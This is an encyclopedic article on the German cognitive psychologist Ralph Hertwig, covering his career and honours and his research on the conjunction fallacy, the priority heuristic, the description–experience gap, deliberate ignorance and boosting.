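# Ralph Hertwig: career and research on human decision-making

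## Education, posts and honors

Ralph Hertwig (born 4 November 1963 in Heilbronn) is a German cognitive psychologist who studies how people make judgments and decisions with limited knowledge and time and an uncertain future. He is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where he has headed the Center for Adaptive Rationality (ARC) since 2012. Before that he was a professor at the University of Basel.

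Hertwig's work draws on the concepts of bounded rationality, heuristics and ecological rationality. Bounded rationality means deciding with limited information, time and mental capacity. The American scholar Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to challenge economic models in which a person knows every option, assigns a probability to every outcome and picks the best option. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses little information and few steps, such as copying what most other people do. Ecological rationality is the view that the quality of a decision rule depends on how well it fits the environment in which a person uses it.

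The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Report 2011-2013* gives the example of "trust your doctor", a heuristic that patients can follow with almost no medical knowledge. It was once highly efficient, but it can lead patients astray where physicians have conflicts of interest with them. Whether the rule is good therefore depends on the environment in which it is used. In the same report, Hertwig's center claims that simple rules can be as accurate as strategies that use as much information and computation as possible, and are sometimes more accurate. Researchers still have to find out in which environments a heuristic does better than such strategies and in which it does worse.

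### The dispute over standards

When Hertwig was a student, the best-known research on judgment came from the Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. From the early 1970s they gave people short problems about probability and found that the answers often departed from the rules of logic and probability theory, mostly in the same direction. They concluded that people rely on heuristics, which usually serve them well but also produce systematic errors, or biases. One example is the conjunction fallacy. After reading a description of a person, many people judge two statements about that person more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. Probability theory rules this out, because whenever both statements are true, each one is true.

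The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accepted that people gave such answers but questioned the standard by which they were judged to be errors. "Probable" has several senses in everyday speech, so a person may give a sensible answer to a different question from the one the experimenter intended. Hertwig pursued this explanation of the conjunction fallacy in his dissertation. Gigerenzer also thought that accurate prediction was often a better test of a rule than logic, because a rule that breaks with logic may still predict accurately in the world where people apply it.

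Both sides agreed that people use heuristics, and neither held that people always decide well. The difference matters most for policy. If errors come from stable flaws in the mind, it makes sense to arrange people's choices around those flaws. But if errors come from using a rule that doesn't suit the environment, it may be enough to teach people a better rule or present the information differently. Hertwig's center took the second view from the start, and that view led to his later work on boosting, which aims to build people's own ability to make decisions.

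### From Konstanz to Basel

Hertwig studied psychology at the University of Konstanz and received his diploma, the German equivalent of a master's degree, in 1991. He was then a predoctoral student in Salzburg and a research scholar in Chicago, and received his doctorate from Konstanz in 1995. That year he worked at the University of Chicago on a project led by Gigerenzer and funded by the US National Science Foundation.

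These early posts closely follow Gigerenzer's own moves. The table compares the posts listed in *Curriculum Vitae Ralph Hertwig* (2024) with those in *Gerd Gigerenzer*, both from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

| Place | Gigerenzer | Hertwig |
|---|---|---|
| Konstanz | Professor, 1984–1990 | Research assistant, 1989–1990; diploma, 1991; doctorate, 1995 |
| Salzburg | Professor, 1990–1992 | Predoctoral student, 1991–1992 |
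| Chicago | Professor, 1992–1995 | Research scholar, 1993–1994; research associate on Gigerenzer's project, 1995 |
| Munich | Max Planck director, 1995–1997 | Postdoctoral fellow, then research scientist, 1995–1997 |
| Berlin | Max Planck director, 1997–2017 | Research scientist, 1997–2000 and 2003; Max Planck director since 2012 |

The match is complete, but the dates alone do not prove that Hertwig moved each time because Gigerenzer did. In the Konstanz, Salzburg and first Chicago years, the two overlapped only in place and time, and Gigerenzer spent 1989–1990 on a fellowship at Stanford. From 1995 they were explicitly linked, first through the Chicago project and then through Gigerenzer's research group, the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition (ABC).

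Hertwig joined ABC in Munich in 1995 and moved with it to Berlin in 1997. The group studied which rules of thumb people use, when those rules lead to good results, and why. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Adaptive Behavior and Cognition*, the group did not assume that humans and animals have unlimited time and knowledge or that they follow the laws of logic. Its researchers used experiments, computer simulations and mathematical analysis. They also designed graphics that make probabilities easier to understand, for use in medicine, law, business and politics.

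Hertwig was at Columbia University in New York from 2000 to 2002 on a fellowship from the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research. In 2003 he returned to ABC and completed his habilitation, titled *Unbinding Bounded Rationality*, at the Free University of Berlin. In German-speaking countries, the habilitation is a qualification after the doctorate that allows a scholar to teach a subject independently at a university, and it has long been the usual route to a professorship.

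Also in 2003 he became assistant professor of applied cognitive science at Basel, and in 2005 full professor of cognitive and decision sciences. He was dean of research in the psychology department from 2008 to 2011 and dean from 2011 to 2012, and the department twice named him teacher of the year. While he was at Basel, the Swiss National Science Foundation funded several projects on how people decide from experience and one on whether grandparents' involvement affects the health of their grandchildren. The food company Nestlé funded work on the heuristics people use to choose food.

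### The Center for Adaptive Rationality

In 2012 Hertwig became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The Max Planck Society runs its institutes mainly on federal and state money. In *Director at Max Planck*, it promises directors complete scientific freedom and stable long-term funding. Each director heads an independent department and sets its research agenda. When a director retires, the society closes the department and generally reopens it under a new director with a different research program.

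Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974), a directorship such as Hertwig's should last seven years. The society's administrative council then renews it for another seven unless something calls for closer investigation, in which case a committee of five scientists from outside the director's institute makes a recommendation. Renewal is therefore normal, and a director can plan research over decades. In 2013 Hertwig was one of four directors on his institute's board, who elected a managing director from among themselves, usually for two years.

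In February 2012 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Scientist Positions* (2012) invited applications to the new center under the name "Center for Cognitive and Decision Sciences", which was also the name of Hertwig's center in Basel. The positions were open to psychologists, philosophers, economists, sociologists, biologists, computer scientists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, and the contact was Rui Mata, then at Basel. The center began work in October 2012 as the Center for Adaptive Rationality. Some of its staff came from Basel, and its first report to the institute included research they had done there.

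ARC started with four areas of research:

- the simple heuristics that people use in a complex world, both against nature (finding food, fighting disease) and with other people
- how people search for information and learn when they do not know the possible outcomes or their probabilities
- how decision strategies develop from childhood to old age
- how to help citizens, patients, doctors and policy makers decide better

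ARC and ABC existed side by side in the same institute for about five years, each with its own director and staff, until ABC closed in 2017. They shared Simon's ideas and most of their methods. ABC put more weight on the evolutionary foundations of behavior and on risk literacy, the ability to understand statistical information about risks, while ARC put more on search, learning and aging. Their work still overlapped. ARC's researchers also wanted patients to understand medical statistics, and a 2013 book that carries the ABC group's name is called "our book" in ARC's part of the institute's report. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also directed a summer school on bounded rationality together from 2013, and continued after ABC closed.

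### Collaborators and books

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Ralph Hertwig* has a publication list that runs into 2026 and includes 290 journal articles. Hertwig wrote most of his work with co-authors, and many of the papers have someone else as lead author.

During his ABC years, Hertwig worked mainly with Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage. The three studied hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how well one had foreseen an outcome once it is known. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also published on the conjunction fallacy in 1999, and in 2006 they and Eduard Brandstätter proposed a heuristic for choosing between gambles. Hertwig and Lael Schooler examined how forgetting can help simple heuristics work.

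Hertwig began his research on decisions from experience with Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev. Their 2004 paper on rare events became the starting point for work on the description–experience gap, the difference between the choices people make from stated probabilities and those they make after sampling the outcomes themselves. Dirk Wulff, who joined ARC as a doctoral fellow in its first years, later became one of Hertwig's main collaborators on this subject.

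Several other collaborations span Basel and Berlin. Thorsten Pachur worked with Hertwig on how feelings affect risky choices, and then on whether heuristics or algebraic formulas describe such choices better. With Stefan Herzog he developed a method by which one person makes two different estimates and averages them, so that some of the errors cancel out. Rui Mata and Hertwig studied what goes along with a person's willingness to take risks. (Jutta Mata, another early member of ARC, worked with him on family meals and children's nutrition.)

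Scholars from outside psychology shaped two of Hertwig's later research subjects. In 2006, Hertwig contributed to a volume on heuristics and the law that Gigerenzer had edited with the lawyer Christoph Engel. Engel and Hertwig then studied deliberate ignorance, the conscious choice not to seek or use available information. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff worked with Hertwig on the difference between boosts and nudges, which steer behavior by how options are presented.

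Since about 2019, another group has studied online platforms with Hertwig, with support from the Volkswagen Foundation. In this group, Anastasia Kozyreva led papers on content moderation and on what internet users should ignore, and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen led a review of digital media and democracy. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky co-authored all of these. Herzog has also taken part.

Hertwig edited *Heuristics: The Foundations of Adaptive Behavior* (2011) with Gigerenzer and Pachur, and published *Simple Heuristics in a Social World* (2013) with Hoffrage and the ABC group. Later, in Berlin, he published *Taming Uncertainty* (2019) with Timothy Pleskac, Pachur and the members of ARC, and edited *Deliberate Ignorance: Choosing Not to Know* (2020) with Engel.

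### Honors

The German Psychological Society (DGPs) has honored Hertwig three times, including with its Heinz Heckhausen prize in 1996 and its Charlotte and Karl Bühler prize in 2006. The Heckhausen prize goes to an outstanding dissertation, according to the Rhine-Main Universities' *Two RMU researchers receive Heinz Heckhausen Prize 2026*. Hertwig shared the Bühler prize with Axel Buchner of Düsseldorf, according to a press release carried by idw, a German science news service. The DGPs' *Ausschreibung des Charlotte und Karl-Bühler Preises 2024* describes that prize as a way to draw the profession's attention to exceptional work by younger colleagues who have not yet fully established themselves.

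Hertwig was elected to the German National Academy of Sciences Leopoldina in 2009, according to the academy's *Professor Dr Ralph Hertwig*, or in 2010, according to his curriculum vitae. The academy credits him with showing that the limits of the human mind need not be a handicap, and that simple heuristics can also work in complex social settings. He became a fellow of the US-based Association for Psychological Science in 2011 and a member of the Wilhelm Wundt Society in 2012. The engineering academy acatech elected him in 2021, and the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities did so in 2022. He has sat on academy working groups advising on obesity, the COVID-19 pandemic, children's use of social media, and digital media and democracy.

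Hertwig's largest award is the 2017 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Leibniz Prize 2017 for Ralph Hertwig* calls the most important research prize in Germany. It came with 2.5 million euros for up to seven years of research. The DFG chose ten winners from 134 nominees. According to its *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prizes 2017*, it honored Hertwig for his work on how simple rules of thumb can be as effective as complex optimization, and for distinguishing between risks that people experience and risks that they only read about. The DFG added that this distinction explains why society underestimates climate change, which people know mainly from descriptions. This explanation goes well beyond the original experiments, in which people chose between monetary lotteries.

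Hertwig received two more awards in 2026. One was the Maurice Allais Foundation's Allais Memorial Prize in Behavioral Sciences, named after the French economist and Nobel laureate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Allais Memorial Prize for Ralph Hertwig*, the prize recognized his work on bounded and ecological rationality, decisions from experience, the psychology of risk, and boosting as an approach to public policy. Gigerenzer won the same prize in 2019.

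The DGPs announced on 8 July 2026 that Hertwig would receive the Wilhelm Wundt Medal, its highest scientific distinction, which includes honorary membership. It scheduled the presentation for 7 September at its congress in Luxembourg. The medal is for active researchers whose empirical research programs have decisively influenced a field of psychology. The society's announcement, *Prof. Dr. Ralph Hertwig erhält die Wilhelm-Wundt-Medaille der Deutschen Gesellschaft für Psychologie* (2026), named three lines of his research: the gap between description and experience, deliberate ignorance, and boosting. The jury also praised his work with computer scientists, lawyers and economists, which it said had broadened the research's reach and applications.

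## Simple heuristics and decisions from experience

### The Linda problem

Hertwig's 1995 dissertation dealt with the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then rank several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Between 80% and 90% rank the combined statement higher.

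This ranking breaks the conjunction rule of probability theory, under which A and B together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould concluded from such results that human minds are not built to work by the rules of probability. He wrote that he knew the right answer, but that a homunculus, or little man, in his head kept protesting. Hertwig alluded to this in the title of his dissertation, *Why Dr. Gould's Homunculus Doesn't Think Like Dr. Gould*.

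In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) explain how everyday senses of "probable", such as plausible, believable or possible, could lead people to this answer. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners work out which meaning a speaker intends by assuming that what the speaker says is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant to the comparison, because the conjunction rule holds whatever she is like. Participants who assume the description is relevant will therefore look for another meaning. If they settle on "plausible", they can rank the feminist bank teller higher without breaking any rule of probability.

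To test this, the two researchers gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" in the problem to an imaginary person who was not a native speaker of German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Of the 15 who broke the rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation. However, the students gave their explanations after ranking the statements, so some may have been justifying an answer they had reached in another way.

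A second experiment, with 90 students in Salzburg, avoided this problem. Some students rated how typical Linda was of each category, then ranked the statements by probability. Because they had already used the description to judge typicality, and asking the same thing twice would have been pointless, they had more reason to read "probability" in its mathematical sense. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%, a larger drop that Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain.

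The share fell further when the question was about numbers of people. Students were asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman had found that such questions reduce the error, and thought that mentioning a definite number of people helps participants see that one group contains the other. To test this explanation, Hertwig and Gigerenzer took out the number but still asked "how many", and 16% broke the rule. When they described 200 women but asked for a probability, 67% did. The wording of the question mattered more than the mention of a group.

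Ambiguity probably does not explain the whole effect. Tversky and Kahneman had also asked people which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, without using the word "probability". The share who broke the rule fell from 89% to 56%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer treated this drop as evidence for their view, but more than half of the participants still chose the bet that was less likely to win.

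### The joint test with Kahneman

Kahneman also objected that participants who see both statements side by side may notice that one group includes the other, which could hide their usual way of judging. In 1996, he and Tversky therefore showed each statement to different people. Even when the question was about numbers, people who judged "bank tellers and active feminists" gave higher estimates than those who judged "bank tellers".

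Hertwig replied that "and" is ambiguous too. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone in either group, so "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean both groups combined. When he repeated the experiment in Munich, the average estimates were 132 out of 1,000 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

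Hertwig and Kahneman designed three experiments together instead of continuing the argument in print. The psychologist Barbara Mellers collected the data and acted as arbiter. The experiments tested a new phrase, "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as two groups added together. Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear with this phrase, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

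The table shows the average estimates for 100 people like Linda that Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Each participant judged only one of the three phrases. In the first and third experiments, participants also judged fillers, unrelated categories such as high school teachers.

| Phrase | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no fillers | Experiment 3: five fillers |
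|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second. Nobody had expected the fillers to matter so much. Both men now thought that fillers lead people to compare categories and that comparing makes the effect more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman suggested that comparison encourages people to judge by resemblance, while a phrase on its own makes them analyze the words. He considered Hertwig's explanation refuted by the first and third experiments, although the second had surprised him. Hertwig pointed out that the fillers in the third experiment had mainly lowered the estimates for bank tellers, so a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear through the choice of fillers.

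Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people do not judge by resemblance under all conditions. Mellers and colleagues presented their "adversarial collaboration" as a new method and published a protocol for it. An *Erratum* later in 2001 acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with two scientific opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

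In *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) found that many people who broke the conjunction rule had understood "and" in a sense other than the logical one. A larger test, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), went against this explanation. It repeated the joint study with 1,032 participants and no fillers, the condition that had favored Hertwig. Replacing "and" with the clearer "and are" made no difference, with average estimates of 18.8 and 19.6 respectively, compared with 9.9 for bank tellers.

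The same participants also judged James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. They did not give higher estimates for "Republicans and artists" than for "Republicans", so the effect does not appear with every description. Chandrashekar and colleagues tested only the ambiguity of "and". Hertwig's earlier argument about the word "probable" rests on different experiments, so their result does not affect it.

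### How forgetting can help

Hertwig next studied rules that work with little information. One is the recognition heuristic, in which a person who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger one. The rule is useless to someone who recognizes every city or none. In *How Forgetting Aids Heuristic Inference* (2005), Lael Schooler and Hertwig used a computer model of memory to show that moderate forgetting can improve such guesses, because people then recognize only some cities, usually the larger ones.

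### The priority heuristic

Most theories of risky choice assume that people weigh each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the simplest version, a person multiplies each payoff by its probability and picks the gamble with the highest total, called the expected value. An 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected value of 3,200. Later theories replace the payoffs and probabilities with subjective values but keep the multiplication and addition. The best known is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979.

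In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people do without this arithmetic. They look at one reason at a time and stop as soon as one is good enough. For two gambles that each have two possible outcomes, none of them a loss, the steps are:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
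2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble in which the minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

In the first step, people round the tenth to a simple number such as 100, 200 or 500. For losses the order is the same, but people prefer the smaller minimum loss, then the gamble in which that minimum is more likely, and finally the smaller maximum loss.

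Two pairs of gambles from Kahneman and Tversky show how the rule works. The first is a choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The minimum gains, 3,000 and 0, differ by 3,000. This is far more than a tenth of the largest gain (400, rounded to 500), so a person following the rule stops at the first step and takes the sure 3,000. In the original experiment, 80% of people chose the sure amount.

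The second pair is a 25% chance of 3,000 against a 20% chance of 4,000. Both minimum gains are 0, so the first step does not settle the choice. Neither does the second, because the probabilities of winning nothing, 75% and 80%, differ by only 5 percentage points. The third step favors the gamble with the higher maximum, 4,000, and 65% of people chose that gamble.

This reversal is a problem for expected utility theory, which replaces each amount of money with its subjective value, or utility. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. If someone prefers 3,000 for sure, its utility must be more than 80% of the utility of 4,000. Dividing both chances by four does not change that comparison, so they should choose 3,000 again. Prospect theory explains the reversal by assuming that people give extra weight to certainty. Under the priority heuristic, the guaranteed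 3,000 settles the first choice, but dividing the chances removes that guarantee and leaves a difference in probability too small to settle the second.

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the rule on 260 problems from four earlier studies. It predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them, against 77% for a later version of prospect theory and between 69% and 79% for two other complex theories. The researchers had set the adjustable numbers in those theories using other sets of problems. When they fitted prospect theory to the same problems they tested it on, it reached between 87% and 99%, but this shows less about how well the theory predicts new choices.

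The rule works best when two gambles have similar expected values. In one problem, people could choose a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19. The chances of winning nothing differ by 12 percentage points, so the heuristic picks the second gamble, but most people chose the first, whose expected value is four times as high. In another set of 450 problems, the heuristic predicted choices better than competing models when expected values were close, but did little better than chance when they were furthest apart. Brandstätter and colleagues concluded that it applies to difficult choices and that people make easy ones differently.

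### Do people decide this way?

A heuristic can predict people's choices even if they don't follow its steps. In many pairs of gambles, several reasons favor the same option, so someone who weighs all of them would make the same choice. Brandstätter and colleagues found some evidence about the process itself by timing 121 students, who took longer to choose when the heuristic required three steps instead of one. For gambles with two outcomes, the median time rose from 9.3 to 10.1 seconds.

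Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen looked at the process more directly in *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (2008). They hid the payoffs and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded the order in which people opened the boxes. Someone who follows the heuristic should compare the same feature across both gambles, such as the two minimum gains. Instead, participants often moved between a payoff and its probability, as they would if combining the two.

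The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found choices that the heuristic cannot explain. In one pair of urns, the first held 85 marbles worth $100 and 15 worth $50, while the second held 95 worth $100 and 5 worth $7. Only 20% of people chose the second urn. Birnbaum then divided the marbles among more colors, without changing how many were worth each amount, and 63% chose the second urn. The heuristic predicts that people will choose the first urn both times, because that urn's minimum gain is $43 higher.

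Brandstätter and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a researcher can always construct problems on which a given model fails, so they tested the heuristic on existing sets of problems, several of which other researchers had designed to support rival theories. This is a fair defense of the heuristic's average accuracy, but it does not explain why people changed their minds about the urns.

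Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig replied to Johnson's team in *Postscript* (2008), noting that only 3 of 28 tests had gone significantly against the heuristic. But they agreed with their critics that one of these, the test of movements between payoffs and probabilities, mattered more than the others.

The three later worked with Thorsten Pachur on *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, which gave the heuristic a smaller role. People seemed to rely on it more when choices were difficult, and to trade off payoffs against probabilities when choices were easy. They may not have multiplied payoffs by probabilities even in the easy choices, since people in another study often gave reasons as simple as "$900 is a lot more than $125". The priority heuristic is therefore better supported as a way to predict difficult choices than as a general account of how people decide.

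### Decisions from experience

Participants could read the exact probabilities in all these gambles. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn probabilities from experience, for example when they decide whether to back up a computer. Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two situations in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004).

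They divided 100 students into two equal groups. The description group read the payoffs and probabilities of each gamble. The experience group saw only two buttons on a screen, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. These students could click as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. The table shows how many in each group chose the first option, which always had the slightly higher expected value.

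| First option | Second option | Description group | Experience group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points. The first two problems are the pairs discussed above, with payoffs a thousand times smaller. The description group reversed its preference in the usual way, from the sure 3 to the chance of 4, and the experience group did the opposite.

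The pattern arises because people in the description group chose as if they gave rare events more weight than their probabilities justified, while those in the experience group chose as if they gave them less. Most people who read about a 10% chance of losing 32 rejected it, but 72% of those who had sampled the gamble accepted it.

One reason is that people sampled very little, with a median of 15 draws per problem across both buttons. Even in 15 draws from a single gamble, an event with a 10% probability fails to appear about 21% of the time. It should appear 1.5 times on average, but it appears at most once in about 55% of cases. With only seven draws from each button, a given button's 10% event fails to appear about 48% of the time. Many students in the experience group may therefore never have seen the outcome that made a gamble dangerous or attractive.

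Hertwig and Timothy Pleskac showed in 2010 that small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between two options, which makes it easier to choose between them. People who stop sampling early are therefore not necessarily careless. They save time and effort but are more likely to miss a rare event.

However, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that if small samples cause the gap, it may be weak evidence of how people think. A person who never sees a rare loss has different information from someone who reads that its probability is 10%, so the two would be expected to choose differently. Fox and Hadar found that prospect theory could explain the experience group's choices well once they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen, and they argued that the gap was mostly due to sampling error.

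Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig examined this objection in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (2018). They combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people from studies in which participants sampled freely or drew a fixed number of times before choosing. Sampling error from small samples was the largest cause of the gap, as Fox and Hadar had argued. But it cannot be the only cause, because a gap remained even when the samples matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

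The rest of the gap is harder to explain. One possible cause is that people give more weight to their most recent draws, but the meta-analysis found this only where participants could decide when to stop. The gap was also larger when one option was safe than when both were risky. In choices between a safe and a risky option, there were signs that people weight probabilities differently when they learn them from experience.

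## Deliberate ignorance and boosting

People in the sampling experiments stopped gathering information early, likely in part because every further draw took time and effort. Hertwig later studied people who turn down information they could get with almost no time or effort. He says in *Deliberate ignorance can be understood as a cultural skill*, a Max Planck Society interview with him and Engel, that the subject fascinated him because it contradicts a deep-rooted intuition that people are always curious.

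### Choosing not to know

In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), Hertwig and Engel defined deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. For example, a man whose father had Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited disorder, can take a genetic test to learn whether he will develop it too. He is deliberately ignorant if he knows about the test and chooses not to take it, but not if he has never heard of it.

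Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, use the term for cases in which the information is fairly easy to get and could be very useful. Skipping a long manual for a rarely used device would not count. They also distinguish deliberate ignorance from suppressing an unwelcome memory, because someone who does that already has the knowledge.

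People have several reasons for not wanting to know something. Some want to avoid fear, regret or disappointment, like an investor who doesn't check a falling portfolio. Others gain an advantage, like a manager who never asks how a supplier keeps its prices low and can later deny responsibility. Ignorance can also keep a judgment fair. When musicians audition behind a screen, the jury cannot favor men over women, even unintentionally.

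### The Stasi files

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, spied on the citizens of communist East Germany. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 200,000 informants. In December 1991, after reunification, Germany passed a law that allowed people to read the files the Stasi had kept on them.

The heads of the archive saw reading their files as a way for people to take back control of their lives. One of them, Roland Jahn, had learned from his file that a tutor's report led to his expulsion from university and that his lawyer was an informant.

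Most people who suspect they have a file seem not to have asked to see it. Mattea Dallacker, the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock and Hertwig surveyed a representative sample of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 973 thought a file on them might exist, but only 277 of them (28%) had applied to see it. If everyone who suspected a file had applied, the archive would have received about 5.25 million applications. By the end of 2020 it had received 2.17 million, including about 408,000 from West Germany.

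Hertwig and Ellerbrock then looked for people's reasons for not reading their files. In radio and newspaper interviews, they invited people to get in touch if they believed they had a file and had never applied to read it. Of the 161 who responded, five took part in pilot interviews, 22 gave full interviews lasting two hours on average, and 134 answered a questionnaire listing 15 possible reasons. The researchers had collected these reasons from statements by public figures, from the audience at a museum event in Dresden and from the pilot interviews. The table shows the ten most common. People could choose more than one reason and chose about five on average.

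| Reason for not reading the file | Share of 134 people |
|---|---|
| The information is not relevant to my life today | 78.4% |
| Colleagues may have been informants | 58.2% |
| Friends or family may have been informants | 54.5% |
| It could affect my ability to trust people | 44.0% |
| Too much bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| I already know what is in it | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to see East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |
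| It could make me doubt my judgment of character | 30.6% |
| The information is not accurate | 29.1% |
| I want to avoid difficult decisions | 27.6% |

The most common reason, that the information was irrelevant, explains little by itself. Of the 105 people who gave it, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also thought that someone close to them might have been an informant. One man, who used the words "relevant" or "relevance" 21 times in his interview, explained that the names of informants could not change the past but could "destroy friendships". Another man, who suspected a former partner, blamed the paperwork, then added that he did not want to read who had betrayed him. Many interviewees seem never to have considered that the file might clear the person they suspected.

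For some people the choice was political. One man who still identified with East Germany refused to "ask permission" to see a file he considered his own.

No interviewee mentioned concerns such as accountability or punishment, so Hertwig and Ellerbrock conclude that these people put peace with family, friends and colleagues above justice. But people who want to hold informants to account have a strong reason to read their own files, so a study of people who haven't read theirs would mostly miss them. None of the 22 interviewees reported severe persecution such as imprisonment, and the researchers suspect that people who suffered it are more likely to want to read their files. Everyone in the study had also volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for other East Germans who haven't read their files.

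### When ignorance harms others

In *Counteracting deliberate ignorance of academic bullying and harassment* (2023), Offer, Rahwan and Hertwig discuss cases such as a scientist ignoring signs that a colleague is bullying a student. The student bears the consequences, whereas someone who leaves a Stasi file unread personally bears many of the consequences of that choice.

Psychologists have long known that people are less likely to help when others are present. One explanation is that each person feels less responsible. Another is that people may privately reject a norm of helping while believing almost everyone else accepts it. Offer, Rahwan and Hertwig add that bystanders may choose not to know, or not to act on what they know. Junior scientists may do so because they fear retaliation from senior colleagues. A professor who witnesses misconduct by another professor may instead want to avoid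 an upsetting confrontation, or guilt about not helping. Bullies, too, can ignore the distress they cause, which helps them keep their status and a good opinion of themselves.

These are proposed motives, and the argument does not establish how common each one is. It does explain why deliberate ignorance is neither good nor bad in general. Some people leave Stasi files unread to avoid distress, and some bystanders ignore bullying for the same reason, but the bystanders leave another person without help.

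### Nudges and boosts

Choosing well what to ignore takes skill, as do most other decisions, and Hertwig's work on boosting is about how people can acquire such skills. He developed the idea with Grüne-Yanoff as an alternative to nudging, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized in 2008. A nudge steers behavior through how options are presented, without removing any or changing prices, while a boost builds a person's competence to make decisions or control themselves.

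Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) illustrate the difference with retirement savings. In Save More Tomorrow, a nudge, employees agree now to pay more into their pension whenever they get a raise. The program uses two weaknesses. People find it easier to give up money next year than today, and once in a plan they rarely bother to leave.

A boost with the same goal could teach people simple rules for handling money. In one study, small business owners learned rules such as keeping business and private money in separate drawers and writing an IOU for every transfer between them. At the end of the month, they could see their profit by counting the money in the business drawer. This training improved their financial practices more than a standard accounting course did. A savings boost could also help people feel closer to their future selves. In another study, people who interacted with digitally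 aged images of themselves were more willing to wait for a larger sum of money.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also propose a way to tell nudges from boosts, which is to remove the intervention and keep everything else the same. The intervention was probably a nudge if people return to their old behavior, and more likely a boost if the new behavior lasts.

A default option, which applies when people do nothing, usually counts as a nudge under this test. If an employer stops automatically enrolling new staff in a pension plan, many of them will not sign up. Employees already in the plan would probably stay, but only because leaving takes effort, not because they have learned anything about saving. Some defaults may have little effect even while they are in place. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists a 2024 paper by Dallacker, Hertwig and three colleagues titled *Opt-out defaults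 do not increase organ donation rates*.

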